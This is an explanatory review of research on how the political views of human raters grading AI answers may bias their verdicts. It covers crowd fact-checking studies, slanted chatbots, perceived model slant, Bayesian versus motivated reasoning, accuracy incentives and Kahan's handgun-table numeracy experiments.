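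The effect of liking a speaker may not carry over well to AI answers, which usually have no politician's name attached. An answer that quotes a president or a party leader could still produce the same effect. Draws and colleagues recommend hiding such names where raters don't need them.

### Crowds and professional fact-checkers

Two studies from 2021 asked whether groups of laypeople could do the work of professional fact-checkers, and reached opposite conclusions.

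Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had 1,128 Americans from MTurk rate a set of 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. These lay raters read only the headline and opening lines and spent about 36 seconds per rating, while three professional fact-checkers spent up to 30 minutes researching each article. When lay raters could see the publisher, the average rating from 22 of them, split equally between Democrats and Republicans, correlated at 0.66 with the professionals' average. The professionals' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small, politically balanced crowd could match professional performance.

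Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, collected 12,883 lay judgments of 135 popular articles within 72 hours of publication and compared them with the verdict most professionals gave. Two of the researchers, Sanderson and Tucker (2021), later reported in *A Modest Ox* that a single professional matched the most common verdict of the other professionals 72.8% of the time. Ordinary crowds, including politically balanced ones, matched the professionals' most common verdict less than 63% of the time when the researchers combined their answers with simple rules, such as taking the most common one. Two machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68%, against a professional benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that test.

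Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the difference:

- Godel and colleagues took their articles only from low-quality sources known to publish false stories, while the Facebook set also included mainstream outlets, whose articles may be easier to judge.
- Many of the Facebook articles were months or years old, so the truth about them was well established by the time anyone rated them.
- The laypeople in Godel's study received the full article, while those in Allen's saw only the headline and opening lines. People may judge the two differently.

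The benchmarks also explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Averaging three professionals' ratings removes some of their individual errors, so a crowd will correlate better with the average than with any one professional. If the professionals' ratings vary equally and correlate with one another at 0.62, the correlation with the average is higher by a factor of 3/√(3 + 6 × 0.62), or about 1.16. Dividing 0.66 by this gives 0.57, which is roughly how well the 22 laypeople would correlate with a single professional. That is slightly below the 0.62 between two professionals, so on this stricter comparison Allen's crowd came close to professional performance but didn't exceed it.

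In Allen's data, a crowd of Democrats agreed with the professionals significantly more than a crowd of Republicans did. But the gap also appeared on nonpolitical articles, where Republicans had no obvious position to defend, so some of it must have another source, such as how much people trust mainstream reporting or which Republicans work on MTurk. The researchers urge caution because the sample wasn't nationally representative.

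The professionals also agreed with each other less on political articles (a correlation of 0.56) than on other articles (0.69). The lay crowd agreed with the professionals equally well on both. A developer who scores raters against one expert would therefore have a less reliable reference verdict on the articles where bias is most likely.

A balanced crowd's accuracy is a poor measure of how biased its members are. Suppose half the raters are on the left, half are on the right, and all have rater A's record. A true left-wing claim would be accepted by 90% of the left and 50% of the right, or 70% overall. A false one would be accepted by 50% of the left and 10% of the right, or 30% overall. The overall figures would be the same for right-wing claims, and for a crowd of unbiased raters like B. The biases cancel out only if several raters from each side judge each item, so a developer who assigns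 one person to each answer doesn't get this benefit.

### Fact-checking with politically slanted chatbots

Some raters may ask an AI system for help, with or without permission. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 705 Americans to test whether people follow a chatbot's factual verdict when its politics differ from theirs. They built two chatbots on the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and was told to reflect left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Both began each reply with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and cited fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

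Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned one of two chatbots about each, and rated the headlines again. Half of the headlines were true, and the set was balanced between left-wing and right-wing headlines. In the first experiment, 412 people used each chatbot for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot for all eight after seeing examples of the outlets each relied on, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other.

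The choice of bot followed politics, more strongly on the left than on the right. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-wing bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-wing one. Three quarters of moderates chose the left-wing bot.

Once people had a bot, they mostly followed it. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
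|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline swayed people about as much as a correct verdict did, but a wrong verdict on a false headline had less effect, perhaps because some people already had good reasons to doubt it.

The political match between person and bot affected trust much less than the bot's verdict did. In the first experiment, where everyone used both bots, trust in true headlines rose slightly more with the bot that shared the person's politics. He et al. measured this difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rating from one group exceeds one from the other group, minus the chance of the reverse. The delta was 0.11 for political match, which they call negligible, and 0.47 for the shift in trust after a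 bot correctly confirmed a true headline.

The match between a person's politics and the bot's mattered somewhat more when the headline was uncongenial. He and colleagues placed participants, bots and headlines on seven-point political scales. In their model of true headlines, each extra point of distance between person and bot changed the gain in trust by 0.099 − 0.051 × the distance between person and headline. For a headline four points away, each point of distance from the bot reduced the gain by about 0.1, so someone three points from the bot would gain about 0.3 less trust than someone who shared its politics. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines, or in the second experiment, where most people had chosen a congenial bot.

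The study reports accuracy for the bots but not for the participants, who rated trust instead of giving true-or-false verdicts. The left-wing bot was correct on 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones. The right-wing bot was correct on 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. People who chose the right-wing bot and followed it would therefore have made somewhat more mistakes, mainly by distrusting true headlines. Their politics would have affected their accuracy more through their choice of bot than through resistance to its answers.

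These results may overstate how readily people follow AI at work, because every participant had to consult a bot and then rate the same headline again, which encourages people to change their ratings. The results may also understate the effect of political slant, because both bots drew on many of the same fact-checking sites. The participants were also using AI answers to judge headlines, whereas raters who grade AI answers have instructions to look for mistakes in them.

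### Perceived slant in AI answers

The largest set of political judgments of AI output comes from Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University. They asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers from 24 language models to questions on 30 political topics and judge the answers' partisan slant, without telling them which models wrote the answers. The respondents made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

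Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans both saw nearly all the models as favouring Democratic views. Respondents saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about the same companies' current products.

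Members of both parties detected a lean in the same direction. If people merely saw bias in whatever they disliked, Republicans would have called the answers left-wing and Democrats would have called them right-wing or neutral. Raters with opposite politics can evidently recognise some of the same features of an answer, at least when they are asked about slant.

A slant rating, however, records whether an answer seems to favour a party, not whether it is correct. The earlier answer about handgun restrictions could seem left-wing whether it was right or wrong, and its accuracy would depend on whether the restrictions reduced crime. An answer that gave equal weight to both sides could also be right or wrong, depending on the evidence. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had no reference verdicts for slant, and for many of their questions there could be none for accuracy, because the answers depended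 on trade-offs between values.

Polarization Research Lab reports that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. That is probably an improvement on questions about values. But on whether human activity is warming the climate, an answer made more balanced to seem neutral would be less accurate. If raters mark an answer inaccurate because it sounds partisan, their verdicts will reward this kind of balance.

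### The politics of people who grade AI answers

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that both recorded the politics of people grading AI answers and scored their verdicts on contested topics.

The closest match is a study of Community Notes, the system on the social media platform X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares users' ratings of notes written by language models with those of notes written by people. The researchers divided raters into left, neutral and right groups, and all three rated the AI notes more positively. This suggests that AI-written notes can appeal to people of different politics.

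The helpfulness ratings don't show how accurately raters judge notes, because a note's helpfulness can depend on its tone, clarity and sources as well as its truth. The political groups are also a problem for measuring bias, because the researchers placed each user on a left–right scale using the user's past pattern of ratings, not a question about party or ideology. A person counts as left-leaning because they rate notes as other left-leaning users do, so using the same pattern as evidence that politics affects ratings would be circular.

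### Differences between topics

In theory, the political effect should vary by topic, since only some beliefs have become signs of group identity. The studies of paid raters do little to test this. Roitero and colleagues did not break down their results by the statement's subject, and their finding on climate concerned raters' opinions about regulation, not their judgments of claims about climate. La Barbera and colleagues say that *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), a study of COVID-19 statements, confirmed the biases that the group had observed earlier, but they don't say how large those biases were, which prevents a comparison with other subjects.

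The best numbers come from Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, who found a larger bias on vaccine claims than on political headlines. But they classed a vaccine claim as congenial if it fit a person's attitude to the vaccines. That attitude is closer to the content of a vaccine claim than a party label is to the content of a headline, so some of the difference may come from the method. The German scale covers climate and security, but its claims were chosen in a way that rules out comparing average effects.

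There are no comparable figures for guns and economics separately. Claims can also be hard to sort by topic. One Australian statement in Roitero's set, that scrapping the carbon tax would leave every household $550 a year better off, concerns both climate policy and household finances. A useful comparison would need the same raters to judge claims on each topic, with the claims similar in difficulty and equal numbers favouring each side. Until someone runs one, a developer has no good reason to assume that a bias measured on vaccines will be the same size on guns.

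### Politics compared with truth

In the fourth headline experiment by Gawronski, Ng and Luke, acceptance of a headline depended more on whether it suited a participant's politics than on whether it was true. For a person with the experiment's average scores, changing a headline from false to true raises acceptance by about 20 percentage points. Changing it from one that goes against the person's politics to one that suits them raises acceptance by about 30 points.

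The order seems to reverse for politicians' statements, where crowd averages rose with the expert's verdict but the effect of sharing the politician's party was too small for Draws and colleagues to detect. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Gawronski's team chose headlines for their strong partisan slant and gave people no means of checking them. Many of the politicians' statements were on dull subjects, such as prekindergarten places, and raters had to find a web page to support each verdict. Careless answers in the MTurk data may also have hidden some of the political effect.

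AI answers on contested topics probably lie between these cases. Raters can often look things up, and they see no party label, but an answer about gun control or immigration can be as partisan as a headline. Politics is irrelevant to most other answers. Suppose 5% of the answers in a batch are on contested topics, half of them favour each side, and raters are 30 percentage points more likely to accept an answer that favours their own side than one that favours the other (the figures are invented, apart from the 30 points). The acceptance rates of left-wing and right-wing raters would differ by 30 points on each contested answer, but the average gap per answer across the whole batch would be only 1.5 points. Both groups would accept the same share of the batch, so a developer who checked only overall acceptance rates would see no political difference.

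## Why raters on opposite sides disagree: motive, prior knowledge and insincere answers

Suppose a left-wing rater marks the earlier answer about handgun restrictions accurate, and a right-wing rater marks it inaccurate. The right-wing rater may be judging the evidence harshly to protect their political identity. Or they may have no preference for either conclusion, but find the answer implausible because they have read for years that such laws don't work. They may also think the answer is right and mark it wrong anyway to support their side.

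An employer would see the same verdict whatever its cause. The cause still matters because a bonus for accuracy might stop insincere answers but would not change an honest belief.

### How different prior beliefs can look like bias

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. It shows how two people can disagree about the same study without either wanting a particular result.

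In an example with invented numbers, two raters disagree about whether the handgun law reduced crime. Lena, on the left, starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that it did, while Rob, on the right, thinks there is a 20% chance. Both then read a study that concludes the law did reduce crime. Neither can tell how good the study is, so both give it a 50% chance of being sound and a 50% chance of being so flawed that its conclusion is no better than a coin toss. A sound study would reach the right conclusion 90% of the time.

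The chance of the study reaching this conclusion depends on the truth about the law:

If the law reduced crime: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

If it did not: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3

The conclusion is therefore 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely if the law worked. Under Bayes' rule, each rater multiplies their prior odds by this number. Lena's prior odds are 80 to 20, or 4, and Rob's are 20 to 80, or 0.25:

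Lena: 4 × 2.33 = 9.33, a probability of 90%

Rob: 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, a probability of 37%

Both have moved towards the study's conclusion. But if they accept whatever seems more likely than not, Lena will mark the answer accurate and Rob will mark it inaccurate.

Lena also ends up trusting the study more than Rob does. The result is what she expected a sound study to find, so her confidence that it is sound rises from 50% to 60%. It surprises Rob, and a surprising result is more likely to come from a flawed study, so his confidence falls to 34%. If the study had found that the law didn't reduce crime, the two figures would be swapped. An observer would see each of them praise studies that suit their politics and doubt the others, which looks just like motivated reasoning.

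Another rater, Max, starts at 37% and ignores the study because he dislikes its conclusion. He also ends at 37% and gives the same verdict as Rob.

Rob's history could blur the distinction further. His 20% may come from honest reading, but he could also have reached it by dismissing unwelcome studies for ten years. In that case, he would be following Bayes' rule perfectly today, but his verdict would still depend on past motivated reasoning.

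### Why party comparisons can't settle the question

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, argue that political identity and prior factual beliefs vary together in many experiments in this field, so researchers can't tell which of them produced an effect.

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly give people evidence for or against gun control, then compare how Democrats and Republicans respond. Random assignment shows that the direction of the evidence matters, but researchers don't randomly assign people to a party. Democrats and Republicans already differ in what they believe about guns, where they get their news and which researchers they trust, and any of these differences could explain why they respond differently. In a companion article, *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically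 motivated reasoning*, Tappin and colleagues criticize the field's standard designs for the same reason.

Kahan uses political outlook to measure identity, but a person's outlook is also a good guide to what they have read and heard about guns. His measure is therefore open to the criticism that it reflects prior knowledge as well as identity. The Cultural Cognition Project describes political outlooks as "a decent proxy" for the group ties that define people's identities, and doubts that many people define themselves by ideology.

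The problem remains even if people only have to say what a table of data shows. Someone who expects a handgun ban to reduce crime has reason to suspect they misread a table that at first seems to show the opposite, and to look again. Researchers can measure prior beliefs and adjust for them statistically, as Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) did in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. But a few survey questions won't capture everything a person believes about guns, so the adjustment will be incomplete.

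Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023), in *Identity concerns drive belief*, tried to separate identity from other explanations by varying the content of news stories. In three experiments, 1,420 Americans read about the actions of members of their own party or the other party. Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to believe stories in which their own party upheld their values or the other party undermined those values. The researchers concluded that political identity explained this better than general values or existing stereotypes did. (In the German study by Stolp and colleagues, values predicted the direction of bias better than party did.) However, a Democrat who has mostly read about Republican misconduct has some reason to expect more of it, regardless of motive.

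### Identities assigned at random

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, avoided this problem by giving people new identities. They ran two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults recruited through Prolific. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a sham personality test, like the quizzes on entertainment websites, which supposedly determined their group. The researchers randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team.

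Participants then judged whether a series of statements were true. Some favoured Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others favoured Greece. The researchers had assigned people to teams at random, so the teams should have been equally knowledgeable about both countries, and the researchers found no difference in prior knowledge. People still had a lower threshold for accepting statements that suited their own team than for accepting those that suited the other.

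This is the best evidence so far that identity can cause partisan bias. Lena and Rob differ because of what they believed beforehand, but the two teams did not differ in their prior beliefs. If prior knowledge were the only cause, there would be no gap between the teams.

The experiments provide less evidence about why identity had this effect. Kahan's argument depends on people losing standing in their group when they dissent, but participants had no friends on Team Spain and would lose nothing by admitting that Greece had more Nobel laureates. The result therefore fits a wish to think well of one's own group better than a fear of losing standing within it. Some participants may also have treated the task as a game and answered for their team without believing what they said. Random assignment removes differences in knowledge, but it can't rule out insincere answers.

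A few minutes on Team Spain also can't show how much of the gap between real Democrats and Republicans comes from identity. A lifelong identity could have a much stronger effect, since it involves family, friends and perhaps decades of argument. But it comes with decades of selective information too, so prior beliefs could still account for most of the gap. People may also find it easier to say something flattering about Spain than to change firm beliefs about guns.

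### Beliefs can bias judgment automatically

Prior beliefs seem to influence judgments of truth even when people are not trying to judge truth. In the first experiment of *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026), 73 people judged 56 claims on 14 scientific issues of public concern, such as whether biomass should replace fossil fuels. The claims covered both sides of each issue, and some were false. Participants made more errors on false claims that fitted their beliefs, and took longer to answer correctly when the truth conflicted with those beliefs.

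Abendroth and Richter also used a task in which the truth of a sentence is irrelevant. In the original version, people read a sentence word by word and say whether the last word is spelled correctly. They take longer to answer "yes" if the sentence is false, apparently because they unintentionally check its meaning against what they know. In this study, people were slower to answer "yes" after false claims that went against their beliefs. But if a claim fitted their beliefs, they were not significantly slower when it was false, as though it had passed the check. A final experiment with 226 people found both results again after controlling for what participants knew about each claim.

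The researchers asked about people's positions on each issue, not about their political groups, and an automatic check of this kind can happen without any wish to protect anyone. A rater could try hard to be fair and still find it harder to notice an error that supports their own view. A bonus from an employer is also unlikely to eliminate the effect.

### Paying people for correct answers

Researchers test for insincere answers by paying people for correct ones. If people know a fact they dislike and are hiding it, payment gives them a reason to report it without giving them any new information.

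*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports two nationally representative American surveys from 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president. Respondents answered five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and some could earn $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Republicans tended to make the economy look better than it was, and Democrats tended to make it look worse. Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in the direction that suited the respondent's party, minus the percentage that were wrong in the other direction. Payment reduced this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1, but given the margin of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points.

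In the 2008 survey, the researchers offered another group no bonus but told them that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. This worked about as well as a bonus of $2 per question. Each method reduced bias by roughly two thirds, from 9.9 points. Neither made a difference among people who knew little about politics, presumably because they had no unwelcome facts to reveal.

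*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, by Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), reports two similar experiments. In one of them, people could also earn money by admitting they didn't know the answer. Without that payment, someone who has no idea what the unemployment rate is loses nothing by guessing in their party's favour. Payments substantially reduced the party gap in this study too.

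Payment also makes people try harder, so some of the bias it removes may come from lazy guesses rather than from answers that people know to be wrong. In the 2008 survey, the median time spent on a screen was 9 seconds without an incentive, 22 seconds with the appeal and 30 seconds with payment. Prior and Lupia, in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, found that paying Americans or giving them extra time raised the number of correct answers to political questions by 11% to 24%.

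Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, reduced this problem by not mentioning the money until participants had finished reading the data. They showed participants an invented table comparing crime in cities that had and hadn't banned concealed handguns, removed it, and then offered some of them 10 cents for correctly reporting what it showed. The offer came too late to affect how carefully participants read the table, though it could still have made them guess more fairly.

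Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, asked 3,050 Americans whether a table of invented data showed that mask mandates went with more or fewer COVID-19 cases. Before showing the table, they promised two thirds of the participants $1 for the right answer.

In the table below, bias is the percentage of people who were right about a congenial result minus the percentage who were right about an uncongenial one.

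| Study and group | Bias without payment | Bias with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Sood: supporters of concealed carry | 12.0 points | 13.9 points |
| Khanna and Sood: opponents of concealed carry | 14.4 points | −3.9 points |
| Chung and colleagues: people less skilled with numbers | 4 points | −1 point |
| Chung and colleagues: people more skilled with numbers | 15 points | 9 points |

Payment eliminated the bias among opponents of concealed carry but not among supporters. This could mean that people on the left had been answering insincerely while people on the right had sincerely misread the data. It could also be due to chance, because the difference between the two groups' responses to payment was about 20 points with a standard error of nearly 12. A third study, which tested only uncongenial tables, found the same pattern with a smaller effect. In an unplanned analysis of Chung's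 experiment, however, payment greatly reduced bias among conservatives and increased it among liberals who were good with numbers. There is no consistent evidence that one side answers less sincerely than the other.

Chung and colleagues found that payment didn't make people more accurate overall. They couldn't show that it reduced bias, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large reduction. Only about 42% of people read the table correctly with or without payment, and paying people a dollar can't help those who don't know how to compare the figures.

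In recent work, paying for accuracy has reduced partisan gaps most in forecasts. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans to predict inflation before and after the 2024 presidential election. A year later, some received a flat $4 and others received up to $10, depending on their accuracy. Among people on the flat payment, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6% after the presidency changed hands, while Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%, a forecast that prices would drop. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%.

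Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the disagreement to "cheap talk", or answers that people give because they lose nothing by being wrong. That is plausible for forecasts that swing so far with an election, although people with money at stake may also have thought harder or consulted a professional forecast. They report that in an earlier study by Peterson and Iyengar, paying people for correct answers reduced disagreement by only a third on more varied topics, including climate change, gun sales and voter fraud. How much of the disagreement is insincere evidently depends on the subject. Payment probably reduces it least when claims are new to people, since they have no knowledge to hold back.

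### Raters who are already paid

Paying raters does not necessarily give them the accuracy incentive tested in these experiments, because the comparison groups usually received money too. Rholes and Wabitsch paid everyone, and the bias shrank only when the amount depended on being right. A rater who earns a fixed sum per answer, with no checks, is in much the same position as the flat-payment group, while one who expects audits and could lose work over errors is closer to the bonus group.

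Insincere answers should therefore explain less of the political gap among audited raters than in ordinary surveys, and honest disagreement should explain more. Written guidelines may also reduce insincere answers, since they usually ask for accuracy and a simple appeal for accuracy worked in 2008. But that appeal preceded only five questions, and raters who read similar instructions every day for months may stop noticing them.

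The wording of the answers could undo some of this benefit. When Prior and colleagues added President Bush's name to their economic questions, the effect of payments and appeals fell by about half, although the drop could be due to chance. An AI answer about inflation that names the president might similarly remind raters which side they are on.

Bonuses can also create a new kind of insincerity. Inflation forecasters earned money for matching a figure the government would publish later, whereas raters would usually earn it for matching fact-checkers or experts. A rater who thinks the fact-checkers lean left could earn the most by predicting the left-wing verdict while privately disagreeing with it. Such verdicts would look less biased but add nothing to the fact-checkers' own.

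Khanna and Sood found that paying people to report what the handgun table showed also made their ratings of the study's credibility more biased. People would concede that the data went against them, then dismiss the data. If raters judge factual accuracy and source quality separately, and audits cover only accuracy, the bias could move to their ratings of sources.

### Whether Kahan's mechanism involves a motive

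Some philosophers accept Kahan's experimental results but doubt that they show motivated reasoning. Their argument depends on how people read the handgun table. In one version, crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 of the cities without a ban and fell in 21. Crime therefore fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and 16% of those without one, so the correct answer is that cities with a ban were more likely to see a decrease. People who focus on the largest number, 223, may wrongly conclude that bans go with rising crime.

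On Kahan's account, an opponent of gun control sees the 223, likes what it seems to show and stops there. A supporter dislikes it, checks the other numbers and, if they are good enough at arithmetic, finds the right answer. When the column headings are swapped, the supporter stops early and the opponent checks the other numbers.

*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) reconstructs this process and concludes that it contains "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". The supporter wants to find a mistake, but then calculates correctly and believes the result because the numbers support it. The opponent makes an ordinary error by trusting a first impression. Neither gives a piece of evidence more or less weight because of what it implies for their group. If this is right, the experiment provides less support for identity-protective cognition than Kahan thinks.

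The objection is strong if motivated reasoning is defined narrowly, so that a person's wishes must change how they weigh evidence. Kunda's broader definition includes selective use of memories and rules of inference, so stopping a search at a welcome answer could well count as motivated reasoning. For an employer, the definition matters less than the stage at which a rater's politics affects the judgment. If raters weigh evidence fairly but stop looking too soon when they like an answer, requiring the same checks for every answer should reduce the bias. It would help much less with raters who complete every check and then dismiss whatever they find unwelcome.

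### Inattention

Pennycook and Rand offer a simpler explanation in "Lazy, not biased". They argue that people fall for partisan fake news mainly because they don't think enough, not because they use reasoning to defend a side. Pennycook told PsyPost that participants "did not act like intense partisans" and that "a bit more effort might go a long way".

Inattention probably explains many of raters' mistakes, especially if they are paid a fixed sum per answer and so can earn more by hurrying. But a rater who marked answers at random would be wrong equally often in both directions. Inattention therefore produces a political gap only when it combines with something else, such as a habit of accepting whatever fits one's prior beliefs.

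The evidence on extra effort is mixed. Extra time had no detectable effect on partisan bias in the headline experiments by Gawronski, Ng and Luke, but in the economic surveys, people who had an incentive took longer and were less biased. This may be because people can often recall or work out roughly how high unemployment is, while thinking longer about an unfamiliar headline gives them little new to go on. Overconfidence may also contribute to the bias. Gawronski told PsyPost that his group was investigating whether making people aware of the limits of their knowledge helps.

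### Different evidence, different pay or different raters

If raters disagree because of their prior beliefs, an employer can reduce the disagreement by giving them more evidence. Suppose Lena and Rob read a second, independent study of the same quality that also finds that the law reduced crime. Lena's probability rises to 96% and Rob's to 58%, so Rob now accepts the answer as well. In *Factual Knowledge can reduce Attitude Polarization*, Michael Stagnaro paid people to learn facts about gun control and found that this can make their attitudes less polarized. Attitudes to gun control are not verdicts on factual claims, but the result suggests that some of the disagreement comes from what people know. The employer would have to choose the evidence carefully, because a one-sided selection would slant the raters' verdicts.

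If raters know the correct answer but give the one that favors their side, changing how they are paid is more promising. The employer could mix in claims that have reliable reference verdicts and pay a bonus for each correct answer. Announcing the bonus only after raters have finished reading, as Khanna and Sood did, would help the employer tell whether they had hidden what they knew or read carelessly. If raters are careless, paying them by the hour instead of by the answer would remove the incentive to rush.

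Identity protection is harder to correct. Max ignored the first study and could ignore the second, and a bonus won't help a rater who sincerely believes the biased verdict. Hubeny told the Association for Psychological Science that few effective interventions address this kind of motivated reasoning. An employer may have to use raters from countries where the topic isn't partisan, or have people from both sides judge every answer.

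A small trial could help an employer identify the cause. The employer would randomly divide raters from both political sides into three groups that grade the same answers: one under normal conditions, one with a shared set of evidence and one with a bonus for accuracy. If the evidence narrows the partisan gap most, prior beliefs are probably the main cause. A large effect from the bonus would suggest insincerity or low effort. If neither makes much difference, identity protection becomes more likely, although the raters' prior beliefs could also be too firm for a few pages of evidence to change.

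## Whether reasoning skill weakens or strengthens the bias

If biased verdicts come from haste or weak reasoning, an employer could reduce them by hiring people who reason well. But if Kahan is right about identity protection, they would make fewer mistakes in general while disagreeing more on contested topics. Psychologists have tested these predictions mainly with one short problem that most people get wrong, about a table of figures.

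### The handgun table

This is the handgun table already described, which asks whether cities that banned concealed handguns were more likely than other cities to see crime rise or fall. One version has these figures:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

The two groups differ in size, so the answer depends on rates:

With a ban: 223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 = 75% saw crime rise

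Without a ban: 107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 = 84% saw crime rise

Crime rose less often in cities with a ban, so these figures favour the ban.

Two tempting shortcuts give the opposite answer. One is to compare 223 with 75, which shows that crime usually rose in cities with a ban but leaves out that it rose at an even higher rate in cities without one. The other is to compare 223 with 107. Crime did rise in more cities with a ban than without, but the table contains more than twice as many cities with a ban.

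Swapping the column headings reverses the correct answer, and both shortcuts still lead to the wrong one. An experimenter can therefore give some people data that fits their political views and others data that doesn't, without changing the problem's difficulty.

### The original experiment

For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (final version published in 2017), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave the problem to 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. They randomly assigned each person one of four versions. Two were about the handgun ban, and two used the same numbers to describe a new skin cream that might make rashes better or worse. Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and scored 3.7 on average.

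Overall, 59% of people chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing, so many probably used a shortcut. In the skin-cream versions, accuracy reached 75% only among people who got at least seven questions right on the numeracy test, roughly the top tenth. In the handgun versions, only 57% of people at that level were correct.

Kahan and colleagues then compared people whose politics fitted the correct answer with people whose politics conflicted with it. Using a statistical model, they estimated an accuracy gap of 25 percentage points among people who scored three on the numeracy test and 45 points among those who scored seven. The skin-cream versions produced no meaningful political gap at either score.

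The next table shows how many percentage points more likely the high scorers were than the low scorers to read the handgun data correctly.

| Correct answer | Liberal Democrats | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial | +32 | +21 |
| Uncongenial | +11 | +3 |

Skill widened the gap because it helped people a lot when the correct answer suited them and little, if at all, when it didn't. It did not make them worse at reading data they disliked. High scorers were about 17 points more accurate than low scorers, averaged over the four cells. So even if the finding holds in general, an employer would get more correct verdicts from numerate raters, although a larger share of their mistakes would favour their own side.

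The size of the amplification is very uncertain. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

Unexpectedly, a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the data showed the ban had increased crime than when they showed it had reduced crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, a prior belief unrelated to party shifted answers about as much as politics did among the less numerate.

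### Attempts to repeat the result

Most later studies support this experiment's finding that people read the table better when the result suited their politics, but few support its finding that this advantage was larger among more numerate people. Researchers who say they have replicated the experiment may mean either finding.

In an early challenge, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) gave several such problems to 66 students and found no sign that numerate people misread unwelcome data. In a guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project website, the psychologist Mark Brandt argued that this was not a convincing test. Only 1% of the students were conservative, and the sample was too small to show how politics and numeracy combine. Margins of error are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so with the original design, a sample of 66 would have widened the margin of error from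 16 points to about 66. Giving each student several problems removes some of this noise, but it can't make up for the shortage of conservatives.

Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters replied to such criticism in 2017. According to Stagnaro and colleagues, they argued that the effect appears only in large, representative samples of Americans, and that failed replications had used small groups of whoever was available. They also reported a successful replication with 1,596 people. That is useful evidence, but a successful replication by an independent team would be more persuasive.

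Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, tested 746 people, most of them British. Half saw the skin-cream table, and the rest saw one about whether stricter entry rules for immigrants reduced radicalisation. The researchers measured politics with Kahan's two scales of cultural outlook. Egalitarian and communitarian participants were generally better at the problem, but their advantage disappeared when the data favoured the stricter rules. Numeracy made no detectable difference to this political effect (P = 0.72 on one scale and 0.87 on the other; values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence of an effect).

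This study had weaknesses that could have hidden an amplifying effect. Connor and colleagues planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money. Their seven-question numeracy test was easy, with an average score of 5.4, so it could not separate very skilled people from moderately skilled ones, and in the American data the benefit of numeracy had appeared mainly near the top of the scale. Participants spent ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, which may have changed how they approached it. But the data showed no sign that numerate people were less partisan.

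Larger studies have mostly reached a similar result. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) reports that Persson and colleagues (2021), who tested 3,000 people, found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of ideology. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports that Baker and colleagues (2020) also did not find more bias among numerate people, even though Baker's team used several polarising topics and tables of varying difficulty.

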